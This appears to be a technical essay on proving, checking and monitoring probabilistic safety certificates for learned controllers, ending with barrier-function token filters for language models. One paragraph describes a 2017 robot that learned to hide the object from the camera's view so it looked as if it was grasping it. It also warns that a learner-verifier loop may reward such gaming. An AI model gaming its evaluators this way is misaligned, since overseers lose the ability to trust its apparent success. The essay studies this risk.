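The learner-verifier loop makes rare verifier errors more dangerous, because it submits candidates until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one invalid candidate in 1,000, independently each time. If the loop submits 100 invalid candidates, the chance that one passes is about 10 percent.

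### A small program that checks the verifier's work

Neustroev describes certificates as hard to find and easy to check. This is true of polynomial certificates, which can be checked using a short algebraic identity. Checking a neural certificate takes a large and complicated verifier, but the verifier can record its steps for a simpler program to check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs that a checker can check. To prove that no counterexample exists, the verifier splits the problem into cases and derives a contradiction in each. For example, the inequalities x ≤ 1, y ≤ 2 and x + y ≥ 4 cannot all hold, because adding the first two gives x + y ≤ 3. A real problem may have thousands of inequalities, and an optimisation program has to find what multiple of each to add. The checker only goes through the cases and repeats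 the sums. If a rounding error caused the verifier to report a false contradiction, the repeated sum does not produce it, and the user gets a warning.

The proof can still be enormous, because showing that a property is true may require checking a very large number of cases, while a single counterexample is enough to show that it is false. If every true property had a reasonably short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Whether they are equal is a major open problem.

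A checker also needs its own justification. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaced it with a program in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and also used Imandra to prove the mathematical results behind the algorithm. An earlier report, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes several checking modes, because more reliable checking is usually slower.

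*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the Imandra program the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and notes that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees lack an equivalent. For a supermartingale certificate, the proof record would have to list the cells of the state space, the probability of each range of disturbances, and bounds on the certificate's next value. A checker could skip the training and the search for a good grid, but it would still have to recompute the bounds in every cell. The checker could be a short program, but its running time would grow with the dimension of the state space, as the verifier's does.

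Using exact fractions would make the second check even slower. Murray found them prohibitively slow for large networks and instead computed the Lipschitz constants in 64-bit floating point with a proved limit on the rounding error, which was orders of magnitude faster. Even a much slower second check would be practical for a pendulum certificate that takes two minutes to verify, but it might not be for the five-variable proof by Kong and colleagues, which took 32 hours.

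If the checker is reliable, the method used to find the certificate doesn't matter. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, which an SMT solver and the proof assistant Lean then verify. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs for properties that hold, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

### Machine-checked martingale theory

A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) accepts a theorem only if a small core program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from fixed logical rules. It would have rejected the zero-control barrier proof, because the theorem is about every time t and the proof doesn't show that every t lies in one of the intervals covered by its induction.

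Much of the mathematics that barrier certificates need is already in the libraries of these systems. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (2022) added about 9,200 lines on martingales to Lean's main library, and *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) covers supermartingales too. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) deals with the random step from one state to the next. It cites a formal proof of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which constructs a random process from its one-step probabilities. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) reports that Lean has included the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality since 2025. This inequality bounds the probability that a martingale with bounded steps moves far from its starting value.

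For a barrier certificate in discrete time, the remaining work seems modest. It consists of connecting the three conditions to the process frozen at the first failure and then applying Ville's inequality. Neustroev lists the best way to formalise the step from function to process as an open question, because one function allows several stopping rules. Continuous time is harder because the proofs also need stochastic integrals, and the zero-control barrier error occurred in that setting.

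Language models have made formal proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's Claude helped write about 3,700 lines of Lean for *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026), under the author's guidance. A referee can use a tool to replay the proofs through Lean's kernel instead of reading them. Murray also developed the Rocq proofs with generative AI, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements because a kernel cannot check whether these are appropriate.

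### How much doubt remains

A kernel can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what the engineer meant. If the formal unsafe set used degrees where the controller uses radians, every proof about it could still be correct. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) addresses this risk by listing where its formal statements differ from the text, and notes that one later extension has no formal proof.

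A formal proof also depends on the axioms it assumes. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) reports that its Lean proofs have no gaps and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Murray's development also assumes standard results about matrix norms as axioms. The program that issues Murray's certificates is separate, unverified Python code, so the formal proof covers only the method. For a neural certificate, the software that reads the network file and passes the weights to the checker may also be unverified.

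There seem to be no statistics on how often machine-checked certificates turn out to be wrong, so any figure for the remaining doubt is a judgement. A total doubt of 1 percent allows an average of 0.17 percent per premise. Given the competition results, a doubt below that average would be hard to defend if only a few people have read the proof and it relies on a single unverified verifier. It looks reasonable for both premises if the theorem is machine-checked, the checker is certified and the definitions have been independently audited. Even then, a doubt of one in a million, which an untested machine would need to support a claim close to 10⁻⁶, does not look reasonable, because a wrong unit or a fault in reading the network file is probably more likely than that.

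## Whether the model and the unsafe set match the world

A proof checker can confirm that a certificate bounds a model's failure probability, but not that the model matches the real system. A safety case needs other evidence that the dynamics and disturbance distribution are accurate and that the unsafe set contains the harms that matter.

### A correct proof with the wrong noise

For the linear system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), which fails at |x| ≥ 2, the bound on the failure probability can depend heavily on the standard deviation of the disturbance w(t). The earlier proofs assumed Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and used the certificate exp(5x² − 20) to show that the probability of failure within 100 steps, starting from 0, is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

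Suppose the real standard deviation is 0.2. By step 100, the state has a standard deviation of 0.46, so the edge of the range is 4.4 standard deviations away, compared with 8.7 under the model. The probability that the state is out of range at that step is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the probability of failure within 100 steps is at least that high, a thousand times the certified bound. Adding up the probabilities for all 100 steps gives an upper limit of 1.3 × 10⁻³ on the probability of failure.

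The quadratic certificate x²/4 no longer proves the loose bound of 0.25, although the bound is still true. The expected value of x²/4 can now rise by 0.01 per step instead of 0.0025, so the formula B(x₀) + cT gives a vacuous bound of 1. A sharper formula that Chen and colleagues review gives 0.63. The exponential certificate no longer proves anything, because close to the edge its expected next value is now about 1,400 times its present value.

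The expected value of x²/4 depends on the noise only through its mean and variance. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples both the variance and the allowed rise c. The expected value of the exponential depends on the whole distribution, especially on rare, large disturbances, because the function is so steep. Its tiny bound depends on the assumption that such disturbances are as rare as they would be under a Gaussian distribution.

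The quadratic bound holds for noise of any shape with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. For example, the noise could be exactly 0 in 99.75 percent of steps and otherwise jump to +2 or −2 with equal probability. The system then stays at 0 until the first jump, which makes it fail. The probability of a jump within 100 steps is 22 percent, which equals the best bound that the quadratic certificate can prove. The bound is loose for Gaussian noise, but no tighter bound can be proved from the mean and variance alone.

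A tighter bound can thus rest on stronger assumptions, and the extra assumptions may be the hardest to test. A thousand independent measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 2 percent. But if the noise is Gaussian, a disturbance beyond five standard deviations occurs about once a day at 20 steps per second, so even a week of recording gives little evidence about how common they are.

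### Proofs for a range of models

An engineer who doubts the standard deviation of 0.1 can look for a certificate that also covers larger values. The function exp(2x² − 8) works for Gaussian noise with any standard deviation up to 0.2, even if it changes from step to step, and proves that the failure probability is at most 0.55 percent over 100 steps. The table compares the assumptions for the same system.

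| Assumption about the disturbances | Certificate | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation at most 0.1 | exp(5x² − 20) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaussian, standard deviation at most 0.2 | exp(2x² − 8) | 0.0055 |
| Any shape, mean 0, standard deviation at most 0.1 | x²/4 | 0.22 |
| Any shape, mean 0, standard deviation at most 0.2 | x²/4 | 0.63 |
| Always below 0.2 in magnitude | deterministic | 0 |

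The guarantee in the last row rules out failure entirely, but its assumption is the easiest to violate. If the real noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, about a third of disturbances exceed the limit.

A safety case can use a tight and a loose certificate together. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the standard deviation is at most 0.1 and certain that it is at most 0.2. The loose certificate then supplies the fall-back limit q_H, and the total is 0.99 · 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 · 0.0055, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. With the tight certificate alone, the total would be 1 percent. Both proofs still assume the same dynamics and independent disturbances, so combining them does not help if one of those assumptions is wrong.

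Errors in the dynamics can be just as damaging. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the applied control by 5 percent in one benchmark, the expected-decrease condition failed at every step of the run. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) addresses quantities that are unknown but constant, such as the strength of a motor. It adds the unknown parameter to the state as a variable that never changes. The certificate becomes a function of both the original state and the parameter, the existing theorems apply to the enlarged system, and one proof covers the whole range of parameter values. The function can have a different shape for each value, so no single shape has to work for all of them.

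Their method can also design the controller, but the resulting rule may depend on the parameter. An operator who does not know the parameter could not use such a rule. A finished controller that acts on the state alone does not have this problem.

Mallik and Žikelić have so far tested the method only on one-dimensional random walks. The walk had to reach a target with a probability of at least 90 percent, and the program divided the parameter range into boxes where it could prove this was possible and boxes where it could prove it was not. In two variants, it classified 87.5 percent of the range within three minutes. In another, it classified 85 percent in 91 seconds but had not reached 87.5 percent after 15 minutes. The smallest boxes lie along the border between the two kinds of box.

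Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, show what can happen when a designer ignores uncertainty in a parameter. Their drone has a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. Weather records can supply a probability distribution for the wind, but nothing comparable exists for the mass, so the guarantee must hold for every mass in the range. They replace the continuous system with a finite model in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. When the mass was at the limit of the range, a controller designed for exactly 1 kilogram fell short of its guaranteed success probability from 6 percent of the starting states. The controller designed for the whole range met its guarantee from every starting state. In a heating problem, allowing for uncertain radiators raised the number of transitions in the model from 52 million to 82 million and the running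 time from five minutes to eight.

### Worst-case choices and nearby distributions

Some quantities are neither random nor constant. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, describe a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand that may lie anywhere in a known range. An imaginary adversary chooses the demand each month after seeing the rainfall. The expected-decrease condition becomes

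E[max B(next state)] ≤ B(x),

where the maximum is over all the adversary's choices. The same condition covers Gaussian noise whose mean and standard deviation are known only within ranges.

Calculating this expectation is hard in general. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan show that if B is concave and the set of possible next states satisfies a convexity condition, a verifier can replace each random input with its mean. This makes the check easy, but the bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, the state can rise in each step by up to a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. Their theorem guarantees that the probability of exceeding 20 within four steps is below 25 percent for starting values up to 4.6. But the state can rise by at most 0.8 in four steps, so it cannot exceed 20 in that time from any starting value up to 19.2.

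Distributionally robust methods cover every distribution within a given distance of a nominal one, usually measured by the Wasserstein distance. The order-2 Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square shift in the disturbances that turns one distribution into the other. Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 apart, so a proof for radius 0.1 would cover the wrong-noise example.

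Such a proof would also have to cover noise with an outward jump of 2 added in 0.25 percent of steps, because √(0.0025 · 2²) is 0.1, the radius. Each such jump causes failure from any safe state, so the probability of failure within 100 steps is at least 22 percent, and no certificate for this radius can prove a lower probability. To allow a bound of one in a million, the radius would have to be at most 0.0002. Estimating just the standard deviation to that precision takes more than 100,000 independent measurements.

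Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with barrier certificates in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*. For a one-variable system, they built the nominal distribution from five samples and designed controllers with a guaranteed safety probability of 90 percent over 40 steps. In simulation under the true noise, the controller for radius 0.1 succeeded in 99.3 percent of runs, and the one for radius 0.01 in 91.8 percent.

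The guarantee does not apply to these encouraging results. The true noise is spread over a range of 5, and most of it lies more than 0.1 from the nearest of any five points, so its distance from the nominal distribution is greater than either radius. In a separate heating problem with five samples, robust design met a 90 percent target in all 100 repetitions, while a controller designed for the sampled values alone met it in 66. Chen and colleagues note that a perfect success rate in that problem does not follow from their theory, which requires the set of distributions to be correct.

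A controller can also keep the distance small. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a low-level controller that corrects for model errors as they occur, and a theorem limits how far the true distribution of states can move from the model's. The guarantee applies at each step where the planner finds a solution, and the paper leaves proving that a solution always exists to future work. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, let a fast controller run for as long as a certified backup can still take over safely. Their program searches only for the switching time and compares the failure rate in sampled runs with a limit that allows for the distance between distributions. They tested this on models of a racing car and a fighter jet.

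### Gusts and opponents

Most of these methods assume that each disturbance is independent of the last, which Badings, Romao and colleagues call a common assumption. An error in this assumption can matter more than an error in the standard deviation. Suppose each disturbance in the linear example has the assumed standard deviation of 0.1 but a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one. At 20 steps per second, this describes gusts that last about half a second. Successive disturbances tend to push in the same direction, so their effects add up, and by step 100 the state has a standard deviation of 0.71. The probability that it is out of range at that step is 0.47 percent, about 360,000 times the certified bound. A histogram of the disturbances would not reveal the correlation, because it ignores their order.

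The usual fix, adding the wind speed to the state, works here if the random changes in wind speed from one step to the next are independent of each other. The engineer then also has to estimate how long gusts last.

Another solution is a certificate that holds at every state for every distribution in a set. The distribution can then change at each step in response to the past, so the certificate covers correlated noise as long as the distribution of the next disturbance, given everything so far, stays in the set. Chen and colleagues formulate this as a game in which the environment chooses a distribution after seeing the state and the action.

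The disadvantage is that the proof then has to cover a deliberate opponent. The jumps that gave the 22 percent limit always push outward, which ordinary wind would not do. Chen and colleagues accept this as a conservative treatment of noise that is unknown but fixed, because requiring the environment to stick to one distribution makes the problem intractable. If a real attacker might push the machine, the set also has to include whatever the attacker could do. In that case, a physical limit on the force is probably easier to defend than any probability distribution.

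### Controllers that see images

The certificates discussed so far assume that the controller receives the true state. Many robots must estimate it from a camera image, so the closed-loop system also includes the lighting, the lens and a perception network.

Suppose the factor 0.9 in the linear example comes from a controller that estimates x from an image and subtracts a tenth of the estimate from the state. Independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 raise the effective noise only from 0.1 to 0.14, and the probability of failure over 100 steps stays below 10⁻⁷. But if a slipped camera makes every estimate 1 too high, the controller holds the state near −1, and the probability of failure is at least 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 500 times the certified bound. The root-mean-square error of the estimates is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

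If the estimation error is at most e at every state, the verifier can treat it like a rounding error and add L_V · L_f · L_π · e to its margin. Justifying e is difficult because a perception network can be badly wrong on a single unusual image.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses measured error frequencies instead of a fixed limit. The main test is a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from an image of the scene, and another chooses the throttle. Peper and colleagues use recorded runs to build a finite model with an interval for each probability of a perception error. A model checker then computes β, an upper bound on the probability of failure across all values in the intervals.

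Before using the car in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more data there and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If that probability is 1 − γ, the failure bound β applies with confidence 1 − γ. In the safety argument, β replaces p, and γ is part of the doubt from measurement. They report that the procedure reliably distinguishes familiar environments from changed ones. However, their model draws a new random effect from the environment at each step, while fog or a dirty lens affects a whole run.

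Other methods include a model of the camera in the proof. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the image for each physical state. The verifier can then calculate which images, actions and next states are possible from a cell of states. A wide cell produces a wide range of images and therefore loose bounds on the actions, so the method splits cells where this matters most. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe image changes as geometric transformations. They argue that the usual model, in which each pixel may change slightly and independently, misses the simple structure of many real effects.

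Both methods calculate the set of reachable states instead of using a supermartingale. They avoid defining safety in terms of pixels, which *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) identifies as a basic obstacle. But the proof covers only the images the generator produces. If the generator never produces low sun or a reflection in a puddle, the proof does not cover those conditions, and the safety case needs a separate comparison of generated images with photographs.

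### What the unsafe set leaves out

An unsafe set can contain only conditions on the variables in the model. For the small race car in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the variables are two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The car fails if it leaves the track, turns too fast, or drives slower than 0.1 or faster than 1.5 metres per second. These limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms on an empty track. If a person were on the track, an emergency stop would count as a failure because the speed would fall below 0.1 metres per second, but hitting the person would not.

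Adding the person's position and velocity would raise the number of variables from five to nine, one more than in the quadrotor proof that covered only 0.2 seconds of flight. Making the unsafe set more complete therefore makes the proof less feasible. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) lets the unsafe set move over time according to the obstacles' dynamics. This approach suits an obstacle that follows a predictable course better than a pedestrian who reacts to the car.

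A modeller may leave out a variable that would capture a harm. For example, a controller could keep the pendulum upright by applying full torque and reversing its direction 20 times a second. The motor would overheat, but the certificate would still be valid because the angle would stay within 30 degrees. Adding the motor's temperature to the state would fix this. The fear that a low-flying drone causes in people below is much harder to capture with a variable, so a safety case has to deal with such harms outside the proof.

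A controller can also meet a specification in a way nobody wanted. In an example from Badings, Romao and colleagues, a drone must reach position 8 or beyond within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. A drone that passes position 8 at a speed of 9.9 satisfies this, even if it then hits a wall. A low speed limit in the target set would exclude this behaviour without adding a dimension, because speed is already a state variable. If a specification has only an unsafe set, such as collisions, a delivery drone can satisfy it by never taking off.

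In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects while people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. If the target set of a reach-avoid certificate had been "the gripper covers the object in the image", a proof of success would have been correct even though the robot was not holding the object. The target would have to refer to contact between the gripper and the object, which requires a model of contact forces. The risk of such a mismatch is greater when a learner-verifier loop is allowed to change the policy, because training then rewards any behaviour that makes the certificate's conditions easier to prove.

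## Monitoring a certificate after deployment

An error in a certificate's model may first become apparent when the machine is running. The operator can compare measured disturbances with the distribution d, as described for the pendulum, but this tests the model, and many certificates have enough slack to remain valid despite a small modelling error. In October 2026, two groups published methods that test the expected-decrease condition itself while the machine runs: Giacobbe and colleagues, and Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their monitors use the certificate and the measured states, and do not require knowledge of the dynamics.

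In a system without noise, one observed rise refutes a certificate whose value must never rise. A single rise does not refute a supermartingale certificate, whose value only has to avoid rising on average. The system seldom returns to exactly the same state, so the monitor cannot average over repeated visits and has to combine evidence from many steps at different states.

### Betting against a certificate

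Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets at every step that B will rise. The gambler chooses a stake λ(t) before seeing the next state, and the wealth M then changes to

M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 + λ(t) · [B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t))]).

B can fall by at most its current value, so any stake between 0 and 1/B(x(t)) keeps the betting wealth M nonnegative. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so M does not either, whatever betting system the monitor uses. M is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5 percent. If the certificate allows B to rise by up to c per step on average, the monitor subtracts c from each change in B and lowers the maximum stake to keep M nonnegative.

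M is an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, if the hypothesis under test is true, is at most 1 no matter when one stops watching. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such measures of evidence as valid at all stopping times, so an analyst may check them continuously. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level does not allow this, because someone who repeats it after every new measurement will almost certainly reject a true hypothesis eventually.

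For the random walk that goes up with probability 0.4 and fails at +10, the certificate B(x) = 1.5^(x−10) rises by half on a step up and falls by a third on a step down. With the stake λ = 0.6/B(x), a step up multiplies M by 1.3 and a step down multiplies it by 0.8. The moves up, up, down, up, up take M from 1 to 1.30, 1.69, 1.35, 1.76 and 2.28, which is still far from 20. If the modelled probabilities are correct, the average factor is 0.4 · 1.3 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 1, so the bet has no expected gain.

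If the chance of a step up has risen to 0.5, the average factor is 1.05, and M needs roughly 150 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 20. At these odds the walk is certain to reach +10 eventually, and in about 13 percent of runs it fails by reaching +10 before the alarm. The fastest failure, ten steps up in a row, raises M only to 13.8.

The test also covers disturbances that depend on each other, because a valid certificate must not rise on average given the whole history. In the earlier variant of the walk where the first step decides all the others, betting the largest permitted stake makes M grow by half at every step of an upward run, so M passes 20 at the eighth step, two steps before failure.

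### Small and local violations

Giacobbe and colleagues calculate how long detection can take. They divide each change in the certificate, after subtracting the allowed change, by the largest fall that was possible. This gives a score that is never below −1 and, for a valid certificate, is at most 0 on average. Suppose that during a violation the average score is at least ε at every step and no score exceeds 1. A gambler who always stakes ε/2 then increases the logarithm of M by at least ε²/4 per step on average. Half of this growth is enough to allow for bad luck, and the monitor raises an alarm within N observations with probability at least 1 − γ if

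N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ)).

Here ρ is the gambler's wealth when the violation begins, which may be below 1 because of earlier losses.

One of their tests uses a linear system whose controller loses part of its effect. With a loss of 20 percent, the average score is 0.038. For δ = 5 percent, ρ = 1 and γ = 50 percent, the formula gives about 20,000 observations. It applies only roughly here, because the scores have no upper limit under Gaussian noise. All three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, with much shorter median delays of between 1,349 and 2,264 observations.

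With a loss of 5 percent, the average score is a quarter as large, so the formula requires 16 times as many observations, about 320,000. The runs lasted at most 32,768 observations, and the three monitors raised alarms in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs.

The three versions differ in how they predict the next score, and therefore in when they bet. One gives all past scores equal weight, another favours recent scores, and the third favours scores from nearby states. The third was much better in a test with a heated building. When the heating lost 8 percent of its effect, the condition failed at about a quarter of the observations, but the certificate stayed within its allowance on average over the whole run. The third monitor learned in which states its bets won and raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two never raised one. With a loss of 12 percent,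 the third monitor's median fell to 732 observations.

In a test with two water tanks and random bursts of inflow, the condition failed at only 5.5 percent of observations, and no monitor raised an alarm in any run. When more frequent bursts raised that share to 11 percent, the monitor that favours nearby states detected the violation in 34 of 50 runs, after a median of 28,507 observations.

Favouring recent scores helps when a fault begins late. In one group of simulated systems, it cut the median delay from 3,204 observations to 575. An operator who does not know what kind of fault to expect can divide the starting wealth among several betting strategies. If the wealth is split equally among five strategies and only one succeeds, that one has to multiply its share by 100 instead of 20.

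Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues, adding disturbances such as gusts, slips and sensor errors. The monitor that favours nearby states raised alarms in 43 percent of runs, compared with about 11 percent for the other two. These figures are not detection rates, because some alarms may have been false. The researchers had slowed the systems down to get longer runs and did not verify the certificates for the slower dynamics.

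### When to bet

The simplest strategy is to bet the largest permitted stake at every step. M is then B's current value divided by its starting value. For the random walk from 0, the alarm comes at +8, always before failure. From +5, however, B starts at 0.13 and would have to reach 2.6 to trigger the alarm, but it is only 1 at failure. This monitor therefore cannot warn of a failure from +5, one of the more dangerous starting points.

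Cao and colleagues compare this direct strategy with an adaptive one, which sets the stake according to recent changes in B and does not bet while B has been falling, to preserve the gambler's wealth for later. The adaptive strategy gradually gives less weight to older changes, because an early fall in B could otherwise hide a later rise.

Each monitor ran 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, with δ = 5 percent. For one valid certificate, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 4.8 percent with the direct strategy and 0.9 percent with the adaptive one. For another valid certificate, neither monitor raised an alarm. These results agree with the guarantee.

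They also tested two invalid certificates. The first became invalid when an extra push began at step 100, and the second, a neural certificate, was invalid from the start. The adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5 percent from 82 percent of starting states for the first certificate and 79 percent for the second. The direct monitor's did so from only 18 and 24 percent. For the first certificate, however, the direct monitor raised an alarm in every run from its best starting state, while the adaptive monitor's highest alarm rate from any starting state was 92 percent.

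### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues also applied the adaptive monitor to π0.5, a much larger controller. π0.5 is a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tasks, all run in a simulator, were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped region around the workspace. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a neural barrier function on 20 normal runs. The function takes 134 inputs describing the arm and the objects, far more than the verifiers in the earlier sections could handle.

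They then introduced faults that rotated the movement commands or pushed the hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46.1 percent). With alarms set to stop the arm and lock its joints, it left the box in 19 (10.6 percent). The monitor raised no alarm in the 30 runs without a fault. Evaluating the barrier function and updating the monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, out of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

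The monitor achieved this by using a lower alarm threshold early in the run. With δ = 10 percent, the usual threshold is 10, but here it started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end. This weakens the guarantee by raising the limit on the probability of a false alarm from 10 to 27 percent. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm still left the box in 22.2 percent of runs.

Even the 27 percent limit holds only if the certificate is valid, and nobody had shown that these barrier functions were. The evidence for a low false-alarm rate is therefore the 30 normal runs, which are compatible with a rate of up to about 10 percent. The monitor read exact positions from the simulator. On a real robot it would need estimates, whose errors would also change the measured value of B.

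Under some faults, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping the arm also does not complete its task, which the policy did in 12 faulty runs without the monitor and in 10 with it.

### Repair from monitored data

A monitor also collects examples of where a certificate fails, and a training program can use these to repair it. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) does this for systems without noise, where two successive states are enough to check the certificate's condition, apart from a small error that shrinks with the time between measurements. The monitor records every state where the condition fails, and the program retrains the controller and the barrier function on those states.

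One test of the method used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Repair raised the share of time the drone was in a safe state from 94.0 to 99.1 percent, and the share of time the condition on the change in the barrier function held from 45 to 91 percent. Retraining only on states where the drone had already become unsafe raised the share of time in a safe state to only 96.6 percent, so the certificate evidently helped to find dangerous behaviour that had not yet led to a failure.

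Yu and colleagues give no guarantee that a repaired policy is better than the old one. The condition still failed almost a tenth of the time, so the repaired barrier function is not a valid certificate.

Yu and colleagues left systems with noise to future work. Cao and colleagues have since retrained a controller and its barrier function together for one such system, and the share of unsafe runs fell from 42.9 to 0.04 percent. For the robot arm, they kept the policy, used three further runs to estimate how commands moved the hand, and then adjusted each command to produce the intended movement. The arm left the box in only one of the 180 faulty runs and completed its task in 101. This correction assumes a linear relation between command and movement, so it suits a rotated command better than, say, a gripper that sticks occasionally.

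### Alarms, silence and fallbacks

The limit δ is the probability of an alarm if the certificate is valid, which is different from the probability that a particular alarm is false. Suppose an assessor thinks a certificate has a 1 percent probability of being invalid. The monitor raises an alarm in half of all runs if the certificate is invalid and in 5 percent if it is valid. After an alarm, the probability that the certificate is invalid is only about 9 percent. After a run without an alarm, it falls to 0.5 percent. Such a run does not reduce doubt about faults that the monitor could not have detected, such as a violation at states the machine has not visited.

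False alarms also add up over a fleet. With δ = 5 percent per flight, 10,000 flights could produce 500 false alarms even if the certificate is valid. To keep the probability of any false alarm across the fleet below 5 percent, the operator can divide δ by 10,000, which raises the threshold from 20 to 200,000. Because M grows exponentially during a steady violation, detection then takes about four times as long.

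A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system stays safe. In the system with the extra push, Cao and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs, but no run became unsafe. The certificate was no longer valid, so the bound was no longer proved. An operator who stops the machine at every alarm will therefore sometimes interrupt safe runs.

The operator also needs a safe response to an alarm. A robot arm can lock its joints, but a drone cannot safely stop its motors in the air. One established solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller takes over from the main one. The backup has to take over while it can still keep the system safe.

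*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that gives earlier warning by looking ahead in systems without noise. At each step, it calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, whatever the controller does, and verifies the certificate there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this took on average less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. For one neural certificate, full verification had not finished after two hours. Extending the lookahead from 4 to 20 seconds increased the number of runs in which the monitor found violations from 5 to 164, out of 323. A longer lookahead gives more warning, but it also covers more states that the satellite would never have reached, so some warnings are unnecessary. Henzinger and colleagues add that a fallback may still react too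 late if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region.

Unlike the betting monitors, this method needs a model to predict the next states. A backup controller's proof usually needs a model too, often the same one the main certificate uses. If an error in that model causes an alarm, the backup's proof may also be invalid, a problem that the delivery drone's parachute does not have.

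## Barrier functions for language models and AI agents

A barrier certificate needs a state, dynamics, a disturbance distribution and an unsafe set. For a drone, researchers can base most of these on physics. A system that writes text or operates software has no position or speed, so researchers have to choose what counts as its state, and that choice determines what a proof can cover.

The dynamics of a single reply are simple. The state is the text so far, and a language model extends it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the process has the Markov property, and the distribution of each draw is known exactly. In this respect a text generator is easier to model than a pendulum. The number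 of states and the unsafe set are harder to handle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text has 10¹⁵⁰ possible continuations of 30 tokens, and nobody has a formula for which of them are harmful.

### The text so far

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety score h may fall, to text. Their score comes from a classifier that rates a text as negative, neutral or positive, and h is the positive rating minus the larger of the other two. A filter rejects every candidate token t for which

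h(text + t) < γ · h(text),

where γ is a fixed number from 0 to 1. If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the filter rejects any token that would bring h below 0.4. With γ = 0 it is a plain blacklist, which rejects only tokens that make h negative.

If h is nonnegative for the opening text and at least one token always passes, h stays nonnegative to the end. The filter checks the condition at each text that comes up, so nobody has to verify it over all texts. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, also prove that the filter changes the model's token probabilities as little as the rule allows. Both results are about the classifier's score, which can be wrong. The classifier was built for complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

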